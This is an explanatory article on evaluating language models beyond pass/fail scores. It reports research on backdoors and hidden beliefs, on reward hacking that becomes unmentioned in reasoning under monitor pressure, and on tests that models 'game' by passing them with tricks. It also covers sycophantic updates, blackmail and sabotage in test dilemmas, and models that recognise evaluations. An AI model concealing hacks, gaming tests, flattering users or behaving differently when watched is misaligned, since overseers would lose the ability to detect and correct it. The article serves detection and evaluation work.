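An evaluator with access to probabilities can use the log-probability of the correct answer to measure how readily the model would give it, without sampling 128 answers. The retrained model's log-probability for the same answer shows how much of that is guessing. Outside benchmarks, a retrained model is rarely available because retraining a large model from scratch is expensive.

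#### Information below the top answer

Private details can remain in the logits even when the model never outputs them. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that scored 100% for forgetting because it gave nonsensical answers when asked for postcodes, although the researchers could still recover many of them. In another test, they restricted the decoder to tokens relevant to the private detail. For one unlearning method, only 3% of the details still counted as forgotten. The NPO method did better on this test.

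Some information a model holds doesn't appear even in its output probabilities. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a small new decoder on the internal vectors at each layer, using part of the forgotten material, and tested it on the rest. It found that current unlearning methods mostly stop the output from using the information but leave it in the internal vectors. Log-probabilities would therefore miss information that someone could later recover by training the model further or reading its internals.

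Researchers still use greedy and top-1 measures. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) scores forgetting by comparing greedy answers with reference answers and counting how often the model's top-1 next token matches the forgotten text.

### Traces on ordinary inputs

The planted behaviours lay in different places, and each needed a different test:

| Planted behaviour | Where it lay | What revealed it |
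|---|---|---|
| Backdoors in image classifiers and coding models | Untested inputs | The trigger |
| Emergent misalignment | Untested inputs | Open-ended questions |
| Emergent misalignment with a trigger | Untested inputs | Open-ended questions with the trigger |
| Preference learned from number lists | Untested inputs | A question on the topic, put to the deployed version |
| Facts that remain after unlearning | Unscored probabilities on tested questions | Sampling or log-probabilities |
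| Facts that remain only in internal vectors | Neither | A newly trained decoder |

Thresholding alone hid only the leftover facts in the fifth row. But comparing probabilities on ordinary inputs could still expose the behaviours in the first four rows if planting them also affects how a model responds to those inputs.

Zhang and colleagues measured that disturbance directly on clean CIFAR-10 photographs. The average KL divergence between the original classifier and the backdoored one was 0.051 nats, even though their accuracies differed by only 0.07 percentage points. The correlation they report between the two models' right and wrong answers implies that one model was right and the other wrong on about 2.6% of the photographs. Either KL divergence or a count of these changes would therefore have shown that the model was different.

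Differences in the model's probabilities wouldn't have shown that it had a backdoor. Any further training changes these probabilities, and the main results include no harmless model with the same amount of further training for comparison. A backdoored classifier trained from scratch diverged more, by 0.193 nats, but probably more because of its new random starting weights than because of the backdoor.

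A backdoor can also leave a smaller trace. In a version designed to stay closer to the original model, the divergence was 0.023 nats and the trigger still worked 99.3% of the time. With less training data, a similar design reduced the divergence from 0.071 to 0.014 nats, and the trigger worked 97.3% of the time. These experiments give no sign of a minimum divergence that every working backdoor must cause, but they cover only classifiers with a few possible answers.

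A method that looks at which probabilities changed, as well as by how much, provides more encouraging evidence for language models. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run a fine-tuned model and its original on the same ordinary text. At each position, they subtract the original model's logit for every token from the fine-tuned model's and note the tokens with the largest increases. They then find the tokens that appear most often on these lists.

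Logit differences can reveal changes that barely affect KL divergence. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "chocolate" in a news story from one in a million to one in 10,000. The KL divergence at that position is only about 0.0001 nats, but the token's logit has risen by about 4.6. If this happens in thousands of unrelated passages, "chocolate" will be near the top of a count of the tokens whose logits rose most.

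Kocher and colleagues applied the logit comparison to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models score highly, and then trained to conceal them. One belief was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. In earlier auditing exercises with these beliefs, some teams failed even after tens of hours of work. The logit comparison produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin", without any prompts designed to elicit them.

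This is good evidence that a hidden disposition can leave traces in unscored probabilities on ordinary inputs. However, the "third" is a generous count, because the researchers matched tokens to a known list of beliefs, and some matches, such as "math" and "Tech", are broad enough to be coincidences. A real auditor would see only the tokens and have to work out what they meant. The choice of text also mattered, since tokens for colours, which point to a belief about Spanish-language answers, appeared when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

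Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data also makes the subject of the fine-tuning harder to detect. The method still worked with twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data, but Kocher and colleagues did not test it on a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase.

An evaluator who has both models' weights can look for a trigger phrase without running the suspect model. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to it. The raw ranking is nearly useless because the rankings for two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes have a correlation of 0.78. Scoring each token against several harmless fine-tunes removes this shared pattern. With this correction, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. A comparison of output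 probabilities would also need a baseline of harmless fine-tunes to separate a backdoor from ordinary further training.

Theory gives a reason to expect some success. The cryptographic proofs that backdoors can be undetectable assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. But according to the same paper, Kaneko argued in 2026 that a backdoor planted by training on poisoned examples must be learnable, and that someone with the weights can therefore reconstruct it.

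The weight comparison has succeeded only on models with about half a billion parameters or fewer, and it failed against an attacker who trained the model specifically to defeat it. Even after the researcher restored every weight that the method examines to its original value, the backdoor's trigger still worked 97% of the time.

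## Training against pass/fail signals

Developers use pass/fail verdicts to train models as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning, a model samples answers to a prompt, a grader gives each one a reward, and the algorithm makes the better-rewarded answers more probable. For mathematics and code, the reward is usually 1 if the final answer is correct or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) states that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning used such binary rewards. Anything a pass/fail test score leaves out is also missing from these rewards, so training can change it without penalty.

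### Ties between correct answers

If the model gives output $y$ the probability $p(y)$, its expected reward is

$$J=\sum_y p(y)\,R(y)$$

With a binary reward, this is the total probability of the correct outputs. It is linear in the probabilities, so moving probability from one correct output to another leaves it unchanged. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and a wrong answer, C. The distributions (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 1, 0) all earn 1, and so does every other mixture of A and B. (With a single correct answer, $J$ is the linear score, which favours overconfidence.)

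A reasoning model's output includes its reasoning and any statement of confidence, as well as its final answer. If the grader checks only the final answer, two outputs with the same answer earn the same reward, even if one is careful and the other presents a guess as certain. Similarly, if the grader relies on tests, a program that solves the problem earns the same reward as one that passes by gaming the tests.

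The starting point and the algorithm determine which of the tied solutions training reaches. Suppose answers A and B are correct and earn a reward of 1, while C is wrong and earns 0. Under gradient ascent on the logits, logit $i$ changes at the rate $p_i(R_i-J)$, where $p_i$ is the answer's probability, $R_i$ is its reward and $J$ is the expected reward. A's logit lead over B therefore grows at the rate $(p_A-p_B)(1-J)$, so whichever correct answer starts ahead moves further ahead. From probabilities of 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.7 for C, training reaches about 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. A goes from twice as probable as B to about eleven times as probable, although both earn the same reward. In a real network the logits share weights, so the numbers would differ.

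Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, describe collapse onto one answer as a common result of binary rewards. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to name a diagnosis for medical cases that have several acceptable ones. When they sampled three answers per case, the model scored 0.62 for diversity, where 1 means that all the answers differ. When they asked the same model for three diagnoses at once, diversity rose to 0.99 and the average number of correct diagnoses rose from 0.62 to 0.67. So the model could still produce some correct diagnoses that repeated sampling with the usual prompt rarely produced. The comparison doesn't include separate samples from the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much variety training removed.

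### How a KL penalty breaks the ties

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model $r$, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The objective becomes

$$\sum_i p_iR_i-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the optimum, define

$$p^*_i=\frac{r_i\,e^{R_i/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_j r_j\,e^{R_j/\beta}$$

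Substituting $r_i=Z\,p^*_i\,e^{-R_i/\beta}$ into the KL divergence turns the objective into

$$\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$, and the second is zero only when $p=p^*$. The optimum is therefore unique, and it is proportional to the reference probability times $e^{R/\beta}$. With the reference probabilities from the example, the optimum looks like this:

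| $\beta$ | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.0001 | 1.20 |

A stays exactly twice as probable as B at every penalty strength, because the penalty preserves the reference model's relative probabilities among correct answers, whatever they are.

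Training against a pass/fail signal can also preserve the reference model's bad preferences among passing programs. Suppose the reference model solves a programming task properly in 9.9% of attempts, passes by tricking the tests in 0.1%, and fails in 90%. As the KL penalty weight $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimal model approaches 99% proper solutions and 1% tricks. Tricks make up the same share of passing programs as before, but users encounter them ten times as often.

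The penalty also does little to stop rare behaviour from becoming more common when it earns reward. Raising the rate of some action from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 adds 0.036 nats to $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r)$. At $\beta=0.1$, this subtracts 0.0036 from the reward, which a rise of 0.4 percentage points in the pass rate more than offsets. Because developers calculate the penalty on training prompts, it does not directly limit changes on other prompts.

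### How far binary rewards move a model

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model even without a penalty. The argument starts from the fact that sampling from a model and keeping only the correct answers gives the always-correct distribution closest to the model, as measured by $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r)$. In the example, that distribution is (2/3, 1/3, 0), at a distance of 1.20 nats. Always answering A is 1.61 nats away, and always answering B is 2.30. The closest distribution is also the limit of $p^*$ as $\beta$ goes to zero.

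They prove that policy-gradient training converges to this closest solution under idealised conditions that treat training as a series of exact projections. Plain gradient ascent on the logits, as in the calculation above, instead eventually puts all the probability on A, which moves the model further than necessary but not as far as B would.

Their experiments support the general claim. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. Some versions used reinforcement learning with a binary reward and no KL penalty, and others used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. At similar accuracy on the new task, the reinforcement-learning versions kept nearly all their performance on six older benchmarks, while the fine-tuned versions lost much of theirs.

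To find out why, the researchers built a small task in which each input has several correct answers. A network sees a handwritten digit and is right if it names any digit of the same parity, so it can label a 4 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They measured how much accuracy the network lost on an older task, recognising clothes. The KL divergence from the original model on the new task explained 96% of the variation in lost accuracy. Total variation distance explained 80%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34 to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

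Supervised fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning when its labels came from the closest correct distribution, so the target distribution seems to matter more than the training algorithm.

This is good evidence that ties don't usually let a model drift far. However, the researchers judged what the model had kept by its benchmark performance, mostly accuracy, so they would have missed any change that didn't affect those scores. They also say they don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

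### Rewards for guessing

Binary rewards encourage guessing, a fault that doesn't come from ties. A model with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.05 if it guesses and 0 if it says "I don't know", so training pushes it to guess. Kalai and colleagues made this argument in 2025 about binary grading in general. It is stronger for rewards than for test scores, because rewards change the model.

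Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, describe the alternative that Kalai and colleagues propose. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns $-t/(1-t)$ for some announced threshold $t$. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering has an expected reward of

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

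which is positive exactly when $p>t$. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3. A model that is 50% sure then expects to lose 1 by answering, so it should abstain.

### Adding a Brier term

Damani and colleagues go further and reward the model for stating how sure it is. Their model writes an answer and then a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

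$$a-(q-a)^2$$

The second term is a Brier score for whether the answer is right. At a stated confidence of 0.9, the total reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one.

An obvious worry is that the model could give a deliberately wrong answer and truthfully report a confidence of zero, which would make the Brier term perfect. To check, let $p$ be the chance that the answer is right. The expected reward is

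$$p-\left[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\right]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence is $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting its true probability of being correct. A deliberately wrong answer earns at most zero.

Accuracy counts for less on hard questions, though. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to the best expected reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. Under the binary reward, either increase adds 0.10.

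The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often couldn't be sure of the answer. They used no KL penalty. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between that confidence and the share of correct answers.

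| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward and Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained on the binary reward had a Brier score of 0.37 on HotpotQA. A model that is right 63% of the time and always gives 100% confidence would get the same score. On accuracy alone, the binary-reward model would rank slightly above the better-calibrated one.

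The pattern was similar on mathematics problems. The binary-reward model had a calibration error of 0.26 and an accuracy of 72.9%, while the model trained with the Brier term had a calibration error of 0.10 and an accuracy of 72.7%. On other subjects, however, the mathematics-trained model with the Brier term was 1.6 points less accurate than the binary-reward model, so the Brier term had no consistent effect on accuracy outside the training subject.

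The new reward improved calibration more than the prompt did. Asking the binary-reward model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Another measure of that model's confidence, the average probability of the tokens in its final answer, had a calibration error of 0.36. A reasoning model usually settles on an answer while it reasons, so by the time it writes the answer out, each token has a probability close to 1. Comparisons of log-probabilities on a reasoning model therefore have to cover the reasoning as well as the final answer. Even so, a right answer had a higher average token probability than a wrong one 72% of the time, while the model's stated confidence distinguished them no better than chance.

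The Brier term determines only the confidence that the model states. Expected reward is still linear in the probabilities of whole outputs, so two texts with the same answer and stated confidence earn the same reward, whatever their reasoning or style. When a model outputs probabilities for a fixed list of options and developers know the right labels, they can train those probabilities directly instead of through a reward. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) does this by using a proper score as the training loss, which has the same optimum without the noise of reinforcement learning.

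### Which proper scores still reward accuracy

Log loss is strictly proper too, but it fails in the same role. Suppose a right answer earns $1+\ln q$ and a wrong one earns $\ln(1-q)$. With an honest confidence, the expected reward is

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

An answer with a 50% chance of being right earns $0.5-0.693\approx-0.19$ on average, while an answer that is certainly wrong, with a stated confidence of zero, earns 0. The model would therefore score higher by deliberately answering wrongly whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Strict propriety guarantees that the model does best by stating its honest confidence in whichever answer it chooses, but not that it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

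Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards avoid this problem. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. They require that honest confidence is optimal, that the reward for a right answer never falls as confidence rises, and that the reward for a wrong answer never rises. They also require that the honest expected reward never falls as the chance of being right increases. For smooth rewards, these conditions hold exactly when

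$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1}=\frac{g'(c)}{c}\le 0$$

at every confidence, and $f\ge g$ at the lowest confidence.

The equation comes from setting the derivative of $p f(c)+(1-p)g(c)$ to zero at $c=p$. The last condition comes from differentiating the honest expected reward $c f(c)+(1-c)g(c)$. The other terms cancel because of the equation, which leaves $f(c)-g(c)$. So greater accuracy never lowers the expected reward as long as a right answer is rewarded at least as much as a wrong one with the same confidence. The equation also implies that this gap never shrinks as confidence rises, so the condition only needs to be checked at the lowest confidence.

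With a Brier term of weight $k$, a right answer at zero confidence scores $1-k$ and a wrong one scores 0, so the reward is safe only for weights up to 1. With an added log term, the reward for a right answer falls toward minus infinity as confidence approaches zero, so no positive weight is safe. But the failure is minor when the weight is small. At a weight of 0.1, a deliberate error has a higher expected reward than the best answer only when that answer has less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right.

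Damani and colleagues prove their result for bounded scores, but some unbounded ones also work. One reward that Tan and colleagues tested gives $c$ for a right answer and $c+\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. Its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit, but it passes the check because both values are zero at zero confidence. The log reward fails because its penalty for being right with low confidence has no limit.

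They also show that every reward meeting their conditions is a weighted combination, over all thresholds, of the abstention quizzes proposed by Kalai and colleagues, plus constants. This result parallels Schervish's theorem about proper losses, with abstaining in place of a yes/no decision. The reward that Damani and colleagues use gives threshold $t$ the weight $2(1-t)$.

Rewards with the same optimum can still favour different mistakes. If the true chance is 0.7, the Brier reward falls by 0.04 whether the model states 0.5 or 0.9. The reward with the unlimited penalty falls by 0.05 at 0.5 and by 0.13 at 0.9, so it pushes an imperfect model towards caution. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, trained models tended to lean in the direction this theory predicts, and models trained on unsafe rewards learned to give up on some questions to improve their calibration.

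### Shortcuts that the reasoning no longer mentions

Better scores for answers and confidence don't control what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers read that reasoning to check for reward hacking, so they may be tempted to penalise signs of it there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates what happens when training acts directly on the reasoning, based on a small run that was not part of any production model.

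*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage reporting that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Someone monitoring the model by counting suspicious words would have reported a large improvement. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

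A KL penalty can have a similar side effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with open models that learned to hack programming tasks. Models trained with a KL penalty hacked the tasks while their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve them. This may be because the penalty covers every token, so changing only the final code can incur a smaller penalty than also changing the long explanation before it. The models trained without the penalty were more misaligned on other tests, so removing it isn't a clear improvement.

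### Training on cases like the test

Training can also improve behaviour on the kind of case tested but barely change it elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Their test places a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

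The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas, had the model respond, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which a judge found no misbehaviour, and fine-tuned the model on them. This is close to training on a binary reward because one simple form of reinforcement learning is equivalent to sampling from the model and fine-tuning on the successes, as Shenfeld and colleagues point out. Kutasov and colleagues say that reinforcement learning on the same prompts had similar effects.

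Training on the first set of transcripts reduced misbehaviour on the test only to 15%. The researchers then added instructions that led the model to discuss its ethics and values as it responded, and removed the instructions before training. Training on these new transcripts reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and using almost three times as much data reduced it to about 1%. The judge had passed every transcript in both sets, so the difference came from reasoning that the pass/fail verdict didn't measure.

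The improvement on the test didn't carry over to separate automated audits of the model's behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it. Scoring the same dilemmas on a finer scale would not solve this problem, because the remaining misbehaviour occurs in other situations.

Training data that looked much less like the test worked better. It consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. With 3 million tokens of this data, the model matched the result that had taken 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and it also did better on an older version of the audit. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, misbehaviour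 on the test rose from about 1% to 19%.

Anthropic had already used the test-like dilemmas to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's blackmail rate on the test was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had changed other parts of its training by the time it trained Opus 4.5, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the dilemmas. Still, Sonnet 4.5's near-zero rate on the test was a poor guide to how it behaved elsewhere.

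## Changes observed in deployed models

People who use a model over the internet can't inspect its weights, and the company running it can change the model, the software or the hardware without changing the name. To see how often this happens, Chauvin and colleagues applied their log-probability test to 189 live services, each consisting of one model from one provider. They sent the prompt "x" to each service every hour for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses.

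There was no record of real changes to check against, so only large shifts counted. A service was flagged when its log-probabilities moved by more than 1 nat on average (roughly a factor of 2.7 in probability) from one set of 24 responses to the next. The shift also had to be at least 12 standard deviations above that service's recent average.

| Provider | Likely changes | Changes per service per year | Services | Years of monitoring, all services combined |
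|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

On average, a service changed about once every 14 months. Most of the differences between providers are based on only a few changes. If every service changed at the average rate, Hyperbolic would still have had about a 21% chance of showing no changes. OpenAI would have had only about a 0.3% chance, so its services were probably more stable than most. They may still have changed in ways too small to count under the rule.

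Of the 37 likely changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Even when a model's weights are public, a provider may be serving an altered version.

Most services can't be monitored this way. Of the 710 that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 returned log-probabilities. The later method, which uses nearly tied prompts, needs only the text of the answer. Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 services for such prompts, but for live monitoring they checked 53 services from an earlier list once a day for 23 days. Eight showed a lasting change, meaning that their answers stayed close to the original mix for at least four days and then far from it for at least as long.

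That comes to about 2.4 changes per service per year, almost three times the rate in the first study. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the services differed and nearly tied prompts react to smaller changes.

### Who changed what, and whether it matters

Only one of the eight changes has a confirmed cause. The provider Together AI announced in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model. During the first study, in June and July 2025, the researchers asked some providers about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

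The size of a shift does not indicate its importance. In one of the changes at Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which probably reflects a superficial change in how the service converts tokens to text. This still counts as one change, the same as replacing the whole model would.

Finding out whether model changes affect users requires testing behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a study by Kirgis and co-authors, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, while its name stayed the same. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Kaplan adds that neither this study nor similar ones establish how small a change they could detect.

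Some changes don't reach the services that researchers monitor. In three incidents in 2025, Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt, the standing instructions that a company puts before every conversation. xAI blamed two incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A monitor that sends "x" to the version of Grok offered to developers would not detect a prompt that exists only on X.

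### Anthropic's infrastructure faults of 2025

In August and September 2025, three separate faults worsened the answers of several Claude models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. One fault affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and grew worse from 29 August, according to the company notice quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025). At its peak, it affected 16% of requests to that model.

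The infrastructure bugs behind Claude's performance issues went undetected for weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that they at first looked like normal variation in performance.

Suppose a fault lowers a model's accuracy by 10 percentage points on the requests it affects. If it affects 16% of requests, overall accuracy falls by 1.6 points. On a 1,000-question test where the model usually scores 80%, the standard error is 1.3 points, so a drop of this size could easily be noise. If the fault affects 1% of requests, as it might in its first weeks, overall accuracy falls by 0.1 points, and no ordinary test would show it.

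A fault like this is harder to detect from log-probabilities than a change to the weights. If requests are assigned to servers at random, a check that sends ten requests has an 83% chance of reaching a faulty server when 16% of requests are affected, but only a 10% chance when 1% are. If the fault is in the step that picks tokens, the log-probabilities may be normal.

### The Claude Code faults of 2026

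Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began complaining of worse results in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. Anthropic's API was unaffected, so monitoring it would not have revealed the problem. At first, neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problem.

The three changes got through for different reasons:

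- **Less reasoning by default.** On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits. The company accepted that trade and reversed it on 7 April after users objected.
- **Lost reasoning.** From 26 March the program was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it delete reasoning on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test, but the bug appeared only in sessions that had been left idle. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
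- **Shorter answers.** On 16 April Anthropic added a length limit to the system prompt after weeks of testing with no sign of harm. When it later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the limit on 20 April.

A finer score would have helped little with the first two changes. Anthropic had already measured the loss in performance from the first, and its tests evidently didn't include the idle sessions that triggered the second. A finer score might have helped with the third if performance on the original evaluations fell slightly without changing their scores. Anthropic gives no margin of error for the 3% drop, and the more evaluations a company runs, the more likely it is that one will fall by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because both models' scores fell.

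The first change also shows that a developer can alter a setting that earlier safety results depend on. Kaplan fine-tuned a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model gave worse answers as the share of harmful training advice rose. A few hundred tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the effect, so lowering reasoning effort to medium might not expose such a problem, but switching reasoning off could.

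InfoQ (2026) describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which contained 234,760 tool calls. The files recorded real work rather than answers to test questions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release.

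OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including the evaluations of behaviour. The A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with those of other users, also looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy, so it had no measurement to support their impressions. The company released the update because the users who tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

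The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test also counted thumbs-up ratings, so it was a poor way to evaluate a model that had learned to earn them.

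Comparing probabilities with the previous version might not have prevented this, because the update was meant to change the model's behaviour and a large divergence would have surprised nobody. Reading the conversations on which the two versions differed most might have shown the testers what felt wrong, but only if someone had included conversations about personal doubts and decisions and then judged the new answers to be worse.

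### How developers have changed their tests

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also said it would block releases for behaviour problems based on testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. Anthropic said more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations for every system prompt change and release risky changes gradually.

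A bigger change is to test on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and have another model count the known kinds.
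4. After release, count them in real use in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

One study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Across the releases it covered, the forecast rates of misbehaviour were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Where a rate changed by at least half, the forecasting method predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual difficult prompts.

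The GPT-5.4 forecasts were weaker on exact rates. When the researchers scored them with log loss, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The largest error was for calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the live product, which better engineering might remove.

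This method addresses the gap that let the GPT-4o update through, because a random sample of conversations includes whatever people ask. A sample can still miss rare inputs. The researchers set their threshold for finding new misbehaviour at about 3 cases in 100,000, and a backdoor's secret trigger would appear far less often than that.

OpenAI has built evaluations from failures it observed in a model that works on long tasks. It found that a model that improved on these evaluations behaved more safely in real use.

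### Models that recognise tests

A test is a weaker guide to real use if the model can tell that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked Claude Mythos 5.2 for this before its release and published its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

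No scoring rule can correct for this. Let $p_T$ be the model's distribution over answers when it believes it is in a test, and $p_U$ its distribution for the same task in real use. If $q$ is the true distribution, the test measures

$$\sum_i q_i\,L(p_T,i)$$

and $p_U$ doesn't appear in it. A strictly proper loss is lowest only when $p_T=q$, but that holds whatever $p_U$ is. Comparing the model with a reference model on the same prompts has the same limitation. In effect, signs of real use act as a trigger, one that is missing from most tests and present in most of the model's work.

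Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the evaluator measures a misbehaviour rate of 0.2%. If it never suspects a test in real use, the rate there is 5%, which is 25 times higher. This is a worst case, because a model that considers the possibility of a test may dismiss it or behave the same way regardless.

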